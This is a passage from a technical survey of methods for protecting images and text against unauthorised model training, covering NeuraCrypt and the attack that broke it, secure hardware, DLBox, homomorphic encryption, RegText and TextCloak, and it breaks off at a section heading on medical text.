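NeuraCrypt does use a lasting key. Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, designed it for a hospital that wants to publish X-rays with diagnoses so that outsiders can build diagnostic models. The key is a neural network with about 23 million random weights, which the hospital never trains and never reveals. It encodes an X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels as follows:

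1. Cut the picture into 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Pass each patch through several layers of the secret network. Each layer multiplies its input by random weights and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU).
3. Add a secret list of random numbers that depends on the patch's position in the picture, and apply a final layer. Each patch is now a list of 2,048 numbers.
4. Shuffle the patches into a new random order for every picture.

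The hospital publishes the shuffled patches with the unencrypted diagnosis. A vision transformer can learn from them because it can treat patches as an unordered set.

Several hospitals can pool their data without sharing a key. Each hospital encodes its data with its own random network, and a single model trains on all the published encodings. The encodings from different hospitals look unrelated, but the shared diagnoses help the model map them to common features. Yala and colleagues tested this on two chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. The table shows the area under the ROC curve as a percentage (guessing gives 50), averaged over five diagnoses and both test sets.

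| Training data | Original X-rays | Encoded X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 80 | 80 |
| CheXpert | 77 | 79 |
| Both, one shared secret network | 82 | 83 |
| Both, separate secret networks | – | 82 |

Neither the encoding nor the use of separate keys reduces accuracy in this comparison. However, the baseline was a small one-layer transformer, and a stronger model might lose some accuracy.

### Matching X-rays to their encodings

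The designers set two public challenges. In the *matching challenge*, the attacker receives a set of original X-rays and their encodings in random order, and has to match each X-ray to its encoding. In the *recovery challenge*, the attacker has the encodings and other X-rays of the same kind, but none of the originals, and has to find a good approximation of the secret network.

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved the matching challenge by turning a weak clue into a strong one:

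1. They drew random networks of their own and encoded many patches with them. From these examples, a pair of neural networks learned to judge whether an original patch and an encoded patch belong together. They were right up to 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
2. To compare a whole X-ray with a whole encoding, they paired up the patches in the best possible way and added the scores. This was over 95% accurate, but with thousands of wrong candidates for each X-ray, only a few percent of the resulting matches were correct.
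3. They then undid the shuffling. The position numbers are the same in every picture, so two encoded patches from the same position resemble each other. This lined up the patches of all the encodings with one another, and the roughly matched originals showed which position was which.
4. With the patches in order, they repeated the comparison. The matches improved, which improved the ordering, and so on.

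The attack matched all 14,643 X-rays in the challenge correctly in under six hours on one machine. It can also reconstruct the secret network that serves as the key. Each matched pair supplies about half a million known output values, so the attackers calculate that about 60 pairs are enough to determine the network. Anyone with a copy of it could attack whatever the hospital later encodes with it.

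### The dispute over what the attack proved

In a reply printed in Carlini and colleagues' paper, NeuraCrypt's designers conceded that its current version was not secure in the matching challenge, and attributed this to its ReLU operations. But they called the setting simplified and synthetic, arguing that an attacker who already has every original X-ray has no reason to attack the encodings. They argued that the recovery challenge corresponds to how hospitals would use the method, and said it "remains unsolved".

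They had some evidence for their position from their own tests, in which they tried to fit a copy of the secret network by making its encodings statistically similar to the published ones. For an encoding with a single linear layer, the copy's error was 0.43 times that of always predicting the average encoding. For NeuraCrypt it was 4.44 times, so the attack failed. However, this rules out only one attack, and the designers' own attempts are weak evidence of what others could devise.

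The attackers answered that cryptographers have long required ciphers to withstand known-plaintext attacks. A patient can obtain a known plaintext, for example, by asking for a copy of their own scan. The attackers also described an obviously insecure encoding that they said would pass the recovery challenge. The designers disagreed, because the published rules also count re-identifying the original data as a solution.

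A second argument concerned a proof of perfect privacy for an ideal encoder, which secretly swaps each image for another with the same label. Yala and colleagues, who had published the proof, acknowledged that nobody could build this encoder without knowing every possible image and its label, and that the proof did not extend to NeuraCrypt. Carlini and colleagues then proved that anyone able to run such an encoder could use it to label new images almost perfectly from two labelled examples. An owner with an ideal encoder would therefore not need to train a classifier. But Carlini and colleagues' theorem applies only if encodings of same-label images are exactly indistinguishable, so it doesn't settle whether a random network could be private enough in practice.

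The attackers therefore showed that someone who has the original X-rays can work out which encoding belongs to which X-ray, despite NeuraCrypt. They gave the attack the complete set of originals, so they did not test what someone with only a handful could do. As the designers said, nobody had recovered X-rays from the encodings without the originals, and Carlini and colleagues agreed that they had no such attack. But they objected to relying on this, because a hospital can't withdraw files it has published, and an attack discovered ten years later would expose the same patients.

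### Later designs from the same group

Some of the NeuraCrypt designers later tested random networks under the harder condition. In *Syfer*, Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022) gave an attacker 10,000 original X-rays and their encodings, and counted the guesses needed to find one correct pair. Random guessing takes about 10,000 guesses.

| Encoding | Average number of guesses | Area under the ROC curve for diagnosis |
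|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.86 |
| InstaHide | 1.0 | – |
| Syfer with random layers only | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Syfer | 8,476 | 0.78 |

Syfer alternates random layers, which form the key, with layers trained on public X-rays to defeat a matching attack. A version with only random layers failed almost at once, which supports the attackers' side of the earlier dispute. The trained layers restore privacy but lower diagnostic performance.

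Publishing the diagnoses in plain form, as with NeuraCrypt, seriously weakened the protection, and the attacker's average fell to between 36 and 80 guesses. Syfer therefore uses a secret key to swap the class names as well, which brought the average back up to between 1,697 and 13,189, depending on the diagnosis. The attacker in these tests was a neural network trained by Syfer's designers, who warn that more powerful attackers may succeed.

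In *PEOPL*, Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023) returned to NeuraCrypt's random networks with a narrower claim. They accept that the encoding is vulnerable if the attacker has some of the same images, and advise owners to remove any public images before encoding the rest. They also say nobody should use the method for sensitive data in the real world yet.

### Training on stolen NeuraCrypt encodings

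NeuraCrypt hinders a thief more than InstaHide does. A model trained on NeuraCrypt's encodings accepts only encoded inputs, as does a model trained on pictures scrambled under one key. Yala and colleagues point out that only the data's owner can therefore use the model directly.

A thief who has some labelled X-rays can get around this by posing as another hospital. They encode their X-rays with their own random network, then train one model on both these and the stolen encodings. The resulting model works on anything the thief encodes. Pooling data with separate keys uses the same procedure, and it raised the area under the curve by 2 to 3 points compared with training on one hospital's encodings. Those averages include test images from both hospitals, so a thief who only wants to diagnose patients from one source may gain less.

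## Standard encryption, secure hardware and training on ciphertext

Learnable encryption, InstaHide and NeuraCrypt all leave some information about the pictures in the released files, because someone without the key must be able to train on them. If only licensed users need to train, the bird agency can encrypt its photographs like any other confidential files.

### Encrypting the files

The agency encrypts the photographs and their species labels with a standard cipher such as AES, which scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes under a key of 128 to 256 bits. It then gives the laboratory the key. Decryption restores the originals exactly, so authorised accuracy equals clean accuracy. It is also fast. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a limit of about 13.9 gigabytes per second for one processor core. At that rate, decrypting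 the CIFAR-10 training pictures would take about a hundredth of a second.

AES needs a suitable mode of operation. If the agency encrypted every 16-byte block separately, identical blocks would produce identical ciphertext, and a plain white sky in an uncompressed photograph would still stand out. Modes such as GCM combine the data with a value that never repeats, so two copies of one photograph produce unrelated ciphertexts. Someone without the key can then train only on what look like random bytes, and has no advantage over an outsider who never had the files. This protection depends on the strength of AES, not on tests of particular countermeasures. Cryptographers have studied AES for decades without finding a practical break.

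A thief can still see how many files there are, how large they are and, if the agency leaves the names readable, what they are called. File sizes can give small hints about the content, since a compressed photograph of a bird against a clear sky is smaller than one of a bird in dense reeds. Packing everything into one archive hides the individual sizes.

If the agency encrypts its photograph files, visitors to its website can't see them. The agency could show small previews, but networks learn well even from the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, so they might learn a good deal from scraped previews too.

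The other drawback is that the laboratory can copy the photographs once it has decrypted them. Hur, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *DLBOX* that code able to read the data can also save it to a disk or send it over a network. Watermarks might help the agency trace a leak, but wouldn't prevent one.

### Decrypting only inside a protected processor

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't look into. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) lists versions from Intel, ARM and AMD for ordinary processors, and describes how NVIDIA has extended the idea to the graphics processors (GPUs) that train most networks. The hardware encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, and it detects tampering. Through *attestation*, it can also prove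 to a remote user which software it has loaded.

With such hardware, the agency could let a rented server train on its photographs as follows:

1. The server loads the training program into the protected environment.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The agency checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has approved.
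4. If they match, the agency sends the AES key over an encrypted connection. The program decrypts the photographs, trains the model and sends it to the agreed recipient.

The program trains on the original photographs in the ordinary way, so the model loses no accuracy, but training takes somewhat longer. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, trained a language model with 41 billion parameters on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. One training step took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it, which is 13% longer. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the difference was 24%. Nearly all the extra time went into encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

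The tests measured only speed and assumed that the hardware was secure. An owner who relies on this hardware has to trust its manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw. In 2018, for example, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secret keys from Intel's SGX, an earlier protected environment.

The agency also has to trust the training program, because a protected processor will still run a program that copies photographs into its output. If the laboratory wrote the program and wants to keep it secret, the agency can't check it in advance.

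### DLBox: limiting what leaves inside the model

DLBox addresses the case where a developer writes the training code, keeps it secret and receives the finished model. Hur and colleagues give the example of a start-up that rents medical data from a hospital. Even if only the model is allowed to leave the protected computer, the developer can hide data in it. A ResNet-18 file takes up 42.6 megabytes, which the developer can fill with encoded pictures instead of useful weights. More subtly, the developer can add a term to the loss that makes the weights resemble the pictures while the model still classifies well.

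No system can block this route completely, because a useful model has to contain some information about its training data. DLBox instead checks that the training treats all pictures alike, using three rules:

- *Augmentation:* every picture must go through the same operations.
- *Gradients:* every gradient must come from a loss that the program calculates in the same way for each picture.
- *Updates:* only these gradients may change the model, and every picture must contribute.

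To enforce the rules, DLBox keeps the pictures in a protected virtual machine and runs the developer's code outside it. The code holds only references to the pictures. It can call trusted library functions to process them, but the results also stay in the virtual machine. DLBox records every operation on every picture and compares the histories. It also checks that the loss function uses no outside variables and that the dataset contains each picture exactly once. It releases the model only if all three rules hold.

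Hur and colleagues measured how many pictures a developer could take out inside a single model. They counted a picture as leaked if its reconstruction roughly resembled the original and another network still classified the reconstruction correctly.

| What the owner allows out | Most effective remaining attack | CIFAR-10 pictures leaked | Chest X-rays leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | Copying the files | 60,000 | 15,000 |
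| Files in a model format | Writing pictures into the weights | 17,060 | 1,853 |
| Models that also classify well | Making the weights resemble pictures | 2,470 | 53 |
| The same, with no deliberate memorising | Reconstructing pictures from gradients | 3.32 | 1 |
| Models that pass DLBox | Reconstructing pictures from the finished model | about 0 | about 0 |

DLBox lengthened training by 4% on average for image models and about 2% for language models. The worst case was 38%, for a very small network on the chest X-rays. These figures don't include any slowdown from protecting the GPU, because the tests used an ordinary one and assumed it was trustworthy.

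DLBox still allows some leaks. The last row of the table covers only attackers who have no similar pictures, and those who do have some may be able to reconstruct part of the data. Developers also need to look at a few examples while debugging, so the owner has to let some pictures out. Hur and colleagues suggest allowing between ten and about a hundred. DLBox doesn't address hardware attacks like Foreshadow.

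A developer who already knows part of a picture, such as one corner of a photograph, can exploit the rules. The developer's code can run every picture through a filter that blanks out those without that corner. All the pictures have then gone through the same operations, as the rules require, but only one photograph affects the model, and the developer may be able to reconstruct the rest of it.

The rules also forbid some legitimate techniques. Blending pictures with mixup breaks the augmentation rule, and oversampling rare species breaks the update rule. Hur and colleagues propose looser versions of the rules for such cases.

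### Calculating with encrypted numbers

*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a server train a model on data it never decrypts, so the owner doesn't have to trust the server's hardware. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers, and the key holder decrypts the result.

A toy scheme, far too simple to be secure, shows the principle. The secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the owner adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

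3 becomes 3 + 20 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,030

2 becomes 2 + 10 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,017

To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 1,001 and takes the last digit of the remainder. For 7,030, the remainder is 23 and the digit is 3. The server, which doesn't know the key, can calculate with the encrypted numbers:

7,030 + 5,017 = 12,047, which has remainder 35 and decrypts to 5

7,030 × 5,017 = 35,269,510, which has remainder 276 and decrypts to 6

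These are the correct answers for 3 + 2 and 3 × 2. (The toy scheme works only for results below 10.)

The random multiples of 10 are called *noise*, and they grow with every operation, especially multiplication. If the server multiplies the encrypted 6 by an encrypted 1, such as 1 + 20 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,025, the remainder should be 276 × 21 = 5,796. But a remainder can't exceed 1,000, so the owner gets 791 and reads the answer as 1 instead of 6.

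### Why encrypted training is slow

Practical schemes also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Most recent work on encrypted training uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that can pack tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. In Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, the server can do nine successive multiplications before it has to refresh a ciphertext.

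This refresh is called *bootstrapping*. In essence, the server runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a fresh ciphertext of the same numbers without seeing the numbers or the key. According to Rho and colleagues, a refresh takes over 100 times as long as a multiplication, and training a network requires a great many refreshes.

The server can only add and multiply, so it can calculate only polynomials. It has to approximate everything else, including division, square roots and choosing the larger of two numbers. For the exponential function, Rho and colleagues use

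eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ) raised to the power 2ᵏ

The server can calculate this by squaring k times. For x = −1, three squarings give 0.344, while the exact value is 0.368. Ten squarings give 0.3677, which is much closer, but a ciphertext can't go through that many multiplications without a refresh.

Language models use a function called softmax to calculate attention weights, which set how much each word affects the processing of the others. Softmax involves exponentials, a division and a maximum. Rho and colleagues replaced it with a simpler function that needs only the exponential, which cut the time for this step from 8.99 seconds to 1.44 seconds.

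*ReBoot* (2025) notes that most earlier work trained only simple models on encrypted data, or only the last layer of a deep network. Networks trained on encrypted images are still tiny. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026), Mihara trained a network with fewer than 7,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, reduced to 196 pixels each. Ten passes over 4,800 encrypted images took 49 minutes on a GPU. Accuracy was 90.35%, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. By comparison, ResNet-18 has over a thousand times as many weights, and CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images.

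### FELID: fine-tuning a small language model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, fine-tuned a two-layer version of the language model BERT on encrypted text. On one NVIDIA H200, a powerful data-centre GPU, they report 650 seconds per training step, eight times faster than earlier work. In each step, the server processes 16 texts of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and updates the weights once, which works out to about 41 seconds per text.

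A complete fine-tuning run needs many such steps. One of the test tasks, MRPC, has about 3,700 training examples. At 41 seconds per example, one pass would take about 41 hours, and the five passes that Zhang and colleagues used would take almost nine days. The time per step also grows in proportion to the number of layers, so a standard 12-layer BERT would need about an hour per step.

Much of FELID's speed comes from how it arranges numbers inside ciphertexts. Adding two ciphertexts adds the numbers in matching positions, but adding numbers within one ciphertext requires slow *rotations* to shift them into matching positions. FELID interleaves the texts in a batch so that it needs far fewer rotations. It also calculates some non-linear functions during the refresh instead of separately. Each training step still includes 919 refreshes, which take 407 of the 650 seconds.

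The eightfold speed-up is relative to Rho and colleagues' method, which took 5,238 seconds when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same GPU with the same encryption library. But Rho and colleagues reported 61 seconds per text on a consumer GPU, using a faster proprietary library. FELID takes only about a third less time than that.

Encryption lowers accuracy only slightly. The average score over three language tasks was 0.7456 with encryption and 0.7504 for the same fine-tuning without it. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, with softmax, scored 0.7542. The model's small size limits performance much more than encryption does. On RTE, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the encrypted model was right 59.57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

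### Who can read the trained model

These arrangements differ in who ends up with a readable model, and therefore in which thefts they can stop.

| Arrangement | Who can read the trained model | Theft it stops | Theft it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | The laboratory that trains it | Copying of stored or transmitted files | Copying by the laboratory |
| Protected processor | Whoever the approved program sends it to | Copying by the cloud operator | Copying by a dishonest training program |
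| DLBox | The developer | Most copying by the developer or cloud operator | Partial reconstruction from the model |
| Homomorphic encryption | At most the key holder | Copying by the cloud operator, even if the hardware is insecure | Copying by anyone who gets the key |

In Mihara's version of homomorphic encryption, the server sees the network's dimensions and the timing, but not the data, labels or weights. The key holder decrypts the finished model. With FELID, nobody can read the whole model. The server has the original BERT weights unencrypted but can't decrypt the changes from fine-tuning. The client has the key but never receives the weights. To use the model, the client sends encrypted text and decrypts the prediction that comes back.

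Homomorphic encryption suits an agency that rents a server to train a model for itself. As Hur and colleagues note, it doesn't protect against a dishonest licensee, because someone eventually has to decrypt the model for the developer. If the developer wrote the training code, that code could put the training photographs in the output file in place of model weights, and decrypting the file would reveal them.

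The agency could keep the model in a protected processor and sell only its predictions. The laboratory would never hold the weights, but it could still train a copy by distillation, using the model's predictions for its own bird photographs.

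## Protecting text: misleading wording and token encryption

The bird agency also publishes text, such as visitors' questions with answers from its experts. A scraper could use these to fine-tune a language model. Text is harder to protect than photographs, partly because words are discrete. An owner can raise a pixel value from 200 to 203 without anyone noticing, but the smallest edit to text changes a character or a word, which readers may notice and which may alter the meaning.

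Large language models can also answer many questions correctly before a scraper fine-tunes them. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, on school science questions with four possible answers. It was right 78.7% of the time without fine-tuning and 91.9% of the time after fine-tuning on clean questions. An owner who protects such questions can deny the scraper only this gain of about 13 percentage points, because the scraper can always go back to the original model.

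Many of the image methods also attach a pattern to each class. A model that writes free-form answers has no fixed classes, so the owner has nothing comparable to attach a pattern to.

### Replacing words with the help of gradients

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Li and Liu (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, used embeddings to adapt error-minimising perturbations to text classification. For each word it might change, the owner looks for the replacement that minimises

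(embedding of the replacement − embedding of the current word) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The total estimates how much the swap would change the training loss. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The current word, "tall", is at (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient there is (0.4, −0.2). For "lanky", at (1.5, 0.6), the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.18, so the loss would rise. For "grey", at (0.5, 1.0), the estimate is −0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.30, so the loss would fall, and the owner writes "a grey heron" instead of "a tall heron". The owner then trains the surrogate on the edited texts and repeats the search, up to a limit on edits per text.

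The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is often a large change. The swap also loses the original word's meaning. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) found the search so slow that they applied it to only 3,200 of 96,000 news items and 500 of 22,500 film reviews. Most models fine-tuned on these partly protected datasets did about as well as on clean data, but with so few texts protected, this is weak evidence of how the method would perform if every text were protected. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to question answering and other tasks it wasn't designed for, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 1.9 points.

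### RegText: inserting rare words that predict the label

Java and colleagues' own method, RegText, needs no surrogate and inserts words instead of replacing them. It looks for words that occur mostly under one label but don't cause it. A director's name may appear mainly in positive film reviews, for example, and a model that relies on the name will misjudge other films. RegText scores a word w for a label y with

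log₂[ p(w, y)³ ÷ (p(w) × p(y)) ] − 2 × log₂(1 + number of times w occurs)

The first part measures how strongly the word and the label go together, and the second penalises common words. Here is an invented ranking for the label "positive" in a million words of film reviews, half of them from positive reviews:

| Word | Occurrences | In positive reviews | Association | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
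| edie | 12 | 12 | −31.7 | 7.4 | −39.1 |
| nolan | 40 | 38 | −28.4 | 10.7 | −39.2 |
| good | 2,000 | 1,400 | −18.5 | 21.9 | −40.4 |
| a word used once | 1 | 1 | −38.9 | 2.0 | −40.9 |
| the | 50,000 | 25,000 | −10.6 | 31.2 | −41.9 |

With these settings, the cube and the penalty nearly cancel each other. For all but the rarest words, the score depends almost entirely on the share of a word's occurrences that fall under the label. Rare names score highest because common words seldom occur under only one label.

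The owner inserts the top-ranked words at random places in every text that has the matching label and more than ten words. Java and colleagues used one word per label for film reviews and news, and ten per label for a third collection, Polarity. With Polarity, a model is trained on ten tasks, such as detecting insults, and tested on 18 others. The table gives accuracy on clean test texts.

| Data | Model | No fine-tuning | Clean data | RegText data |
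|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | GPT-4o-mini | 91.57% | 97.79% | 87.47% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.60% | 97.00% | 87.00% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.70% | 97.00% | 74.00% |
| News, 4 labels | GPT-4o-mini | 77.89% | 98.02% | 83.50% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.03% | 80.00% | 44.00% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 81.97% | 90.00% | 72.00% |
| Polarity | GPT-4o-mini | 63.74% | 72.09% | 67.96% |
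| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.56% | 65.83% | 51.03% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.94% | 65.11% | 57.08% |

In five of the nine cases, fine-tuning on RegText data left the model worse than it started. In the other four, the protection prevented about half to nine-tenths of the gain that clean data would have given. The choice of words explains only part of this. On Polarity, clean data raised the accuracy of the basic Llama-3.1-8B model by 31.30 points. Inserting random words in the same places cut the gain to 20.25 points, and RegText's words cut it to 12.51.

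Readers can easily spot the inserted words. One protected review contains "dynamite edie Dorsey-driven soundtrack! Miss edie Powell's dance numbers". A grammar checker found new errors in only about 3% to 4% of the sentences, but it evidently missed most of the stray words.

A scraper can spot the added words too, by counting how many texts under each label contain each word. After protection, "edie" appears in nearly every positive review and almost no negative ones. Deleting it restores the original texts almost exactly, because RegText doesn't remove anything. Java and colleagues didn't test this countermeasure, but they did try random edits, such as synonyms and spelling mistakes. After these edits, Llama-3.1-8B gained about 63% as much from the protected data as from clean data edited the same way.

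### TextCloak: training a model to write misleading questions

TextCloak, published in July 2026, is meant for instructions and questions with open-ended answers. The owner rewrites each question and leaves the answer unchanged. A language model does the rewriting, and the owner trains it by trial and error, using reinforcement learning:

1. Give the rewriter, which starts as Llama-3-8B, a small batch of clean questions and answers. Have it write four alternative versions of the batch.
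2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of a surrogate, Qwen3-8B, for one step on each version.
3. Measure each copy's loss on a few clean questions held back for this purpose.
4. Calculate a reward for each version, and adjust the rewriter to make versions with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward is

loss on the clean questions + min(0, meaning − 0.9) + min(0, fluency − 0.9)

Meaning is a similarity score between the original and rewritten texts, calculated from sentence embeddings. Fluency compares how predictable a small language model, GPT-2, finds the two texts. A rewrite loses reward only if one of these scores falls below 0.9. Here is an invented set of four versions:

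| Version | Loss on clean questions | Meaning | Fluency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 |
| D | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2 |

The average is about 1.28, so the rewriter learns to produce more text like version B. Version C does the most damage but loses its advantage because it changes the meaning.

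Unlike error-minimising methods, this procedure stays close to the owner's original nested problem because it directly measures the damage on clean questions. Zhao and colleagues argue that a low training loss isn't enough to damage a large model, which has already learned a lot. But the owner still simplifies the inner problem by replacing a full fine-tuning run with a single step.

### TextCloak's results by task and model

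The next table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy after fine-tuning on each kind of data. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that the protection prevented.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Clean data | TextCloak data | Gain prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% | all |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% | 72% |
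| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% | 43% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% | all |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% | all |

The average over the six tasks fell from 69.4% to 51.7%. The science and medical questions account for most of the drop, while the mathematics problems kept over three-quarters of their value. The programming result is uncertain because the test had only 32 problems.

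Ordinary paraphrasing also lowers accuracy somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues used the rewriter without training it, accuracy on the science questions was 81.8%, about 10 points lower than with clean data.

The scraper may use a different model from the owner's surrogate, and the protection then varies a good deal:

| Task | Model | No fine-tuning | Clean data | TextCloak data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
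| School science | GPT-OSS-20B | 21.6% | 86.2% | 57.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 78.8% | 92.0% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | 14.9% | 40.8% | 33.9% |
| Mixed subjects | Qwen3-14B | 44.5% | 55.6% | 16.5% |
| Reading comprehension | GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 85.3% | 70.8% |
| | Mistral-7B | 76.8% | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| Programming | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4% | 65.6% | 40.6% |
| Medical exams | Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 67.5% | 40.1% |
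| | Phi-4 | 17.5% | 61.7% | 53.0% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B scores below the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions, probably because it doesn't give its answers in the required format. Much of its gain from fine-tuning may come from learning that format, which it can learn from protected questions too.

Some of the large drops may also reflect unstable fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues added five random tokens to the end of each mixed-subject question, Qwen3-14B fell to 12.3%, lower than with TextCloak. Random tokens also did more damage than TextCloak to Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, but they did much less damage on most other combinations of model and question set.

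### Paraphrasing, dilution and leaked copies

Zhao and colleagues tried several countermeasures, including adversarial training, paraphrasing the protected questions, converting them to lower case and removing punctuation. The protection generally held. Adversarial training recovered the most accuracy, and removing punctuation recovered the least. The protection was also weaker when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights than when they used lighter methods that train only a few.

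Mixing the protected questions with clean ones from a similar collection did little to restore accuracy. When only a fifth of the 1,000 training questions were protected, accuracy on the science questions was 40.8%, compared with 91.2% when none were protected. On the medical questions it was 32.0%, compared with 62.7%. In the image results, by contrast, even a small share of clean pictures restored most of the accuracy.

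Leaked originals gave similar results. When four-fifths of the questions were clean copies from the same dataset, accuracy was 49.2% on the science questions and 31.3% on the medical ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scraper can't use leaked copies to neutralise the protection without having nearly the whole clean collection.

That conclusion applies to a scraper who trains on everything together. A scraper who knows which copies leaked can train on those alone. Even without leaks, a scraper who tests the model on a few clean questions will notice a fall from 78.7% to 37.7% and can go back to the original model. A scraper could also use leaked pairs to train a model that reverses the rewriting, much as BridgePure did for pictures.

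### Does the text stay useful to readers?

Three people and three language models rated the fluency and usefulness of 20 examples from each dataset on a three-point scale. TextCloak's questions had combined scores of 2.94 for fluency and 2.91 for usefulness, compared with 2.93 and 2.99 for the originals. Questions edited by Li and Liu's method scored 2.03 and 1.65.

A question can still be useful in this sense after TextCloak changes what its author wrote. In one mathematics problem, it inserted the phrase "After locating the other endpoint", which tells a student what to do first. A teacher might object to the hint, and a poet or a lawyer would object to any change of wording. Embedding-based similarity scores can also stay high when a small edit reverses the meaning, such as removing "not" from a medical instruction. The agency's experts would need to check rewritten advice before publishing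 it.

TextCloak also requires text that divides into a question and an answer, which rules out news articles and novels. It leaves the answers unaltered, so if they are long and informative, a scraper could discard the agency's questions and have a language model write new ones.

The computation is manageable. Training a rewriter took about 1.5 to 20 hours on one graphics card, depending on the dataset, and rewriting took at most 1.6 seconds per example. Authorised users need a clean copy because no key reverses the changes.

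### ExpShield: reducing memorisation

An owner may worry more about a model repeating their words than about what it learns to do. ExpShield (Liu, Tran and colleagues, 2024) makes small, hard-to-notice changes to web text. According to Zhao and colleagues, these changes are meant to reduce memorisation and make it harder to tell whether a particular text was in the training data.

That second effect helps someone whose private posts have been scraped. But it could hinder a publisher who wants evidence of unauthorised training, because auditing methods look for the same traces.

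### Replacing every word consistently

Text can also have a key. The simplest approach is to replace every word with a secret code word, always using the same one. The sentence

the heron saw the gull and the gull left

might become

mok tig dap mok ruf sen mok ruf bim

Nobody can read this directly, but it keeps the order and repetition of the words. After seeing enough such sentences, a model can learn that "tig" and "ruf" both follow "mok" and are used in similar ways, without learning that they stand for birds. It can also learn that texts containing "ruf" usually have a particular label.

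An attacker can use the same patterns to decode the text by *frequency analysis*. "Mok" is the most common code word, so it probably stands for "the", the most common English word, and the words after it are probably nouns or adjectives. If the attacker knows that the text is about birds, they can also compare how often each code word occurs with how often species names occur in ordinary bird articles.

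Language models can learn to work out what unknown symbols mean from context, without instructions. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained a model with 150 million weights. Each character received a random embedding that stayed the same within a passage but changed for the next one, so the model couldn't know in advance what any character meant. To predict the next character, it had to work out the role of every character from the passage.

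By the end of a 512-character passage, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.38 equally likely characters, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. The researchers then gave it English text in which each lowercase letter was replaced using a secret key, and trained a small second network to read the real letters from the first model's internal calculations. Near the end of the passages, the key recovered this way was 99.6% correct on average.

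Whole words are harder to work out than letters because there are many more of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap between models with and without fixed word meanings closed much more slowly, since few tokens occur more than once or twice in a short passage. Huang and colleagues prove that, given a long enough passage, a model without fixed word meanings can on average predict text almost as well as one with them. The length that guarantees this grows roughly in proportion to vocabulary size, so going from 128 characters to 32,000 tokens multiplies it by about 250, ignoring slower-growing terms. That length may be far more than 512 tokens, but an owner who encrypts a whole collection with one key gives an attacker millions of tokens.

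The theorem is about prediction, so it doesn't guarantee that an attacker can recover the whole key. For example, two rare species names that always appear in similar sentences may remain indistinguishable. But the theorem does imply that consistent replacement can't stop unauthorised training. As with learnable image encryption, a thief can train a useful model on the encrypted text without finding the key, though the model will expect encrypted inputs.

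### Encrypting tokens in medical text

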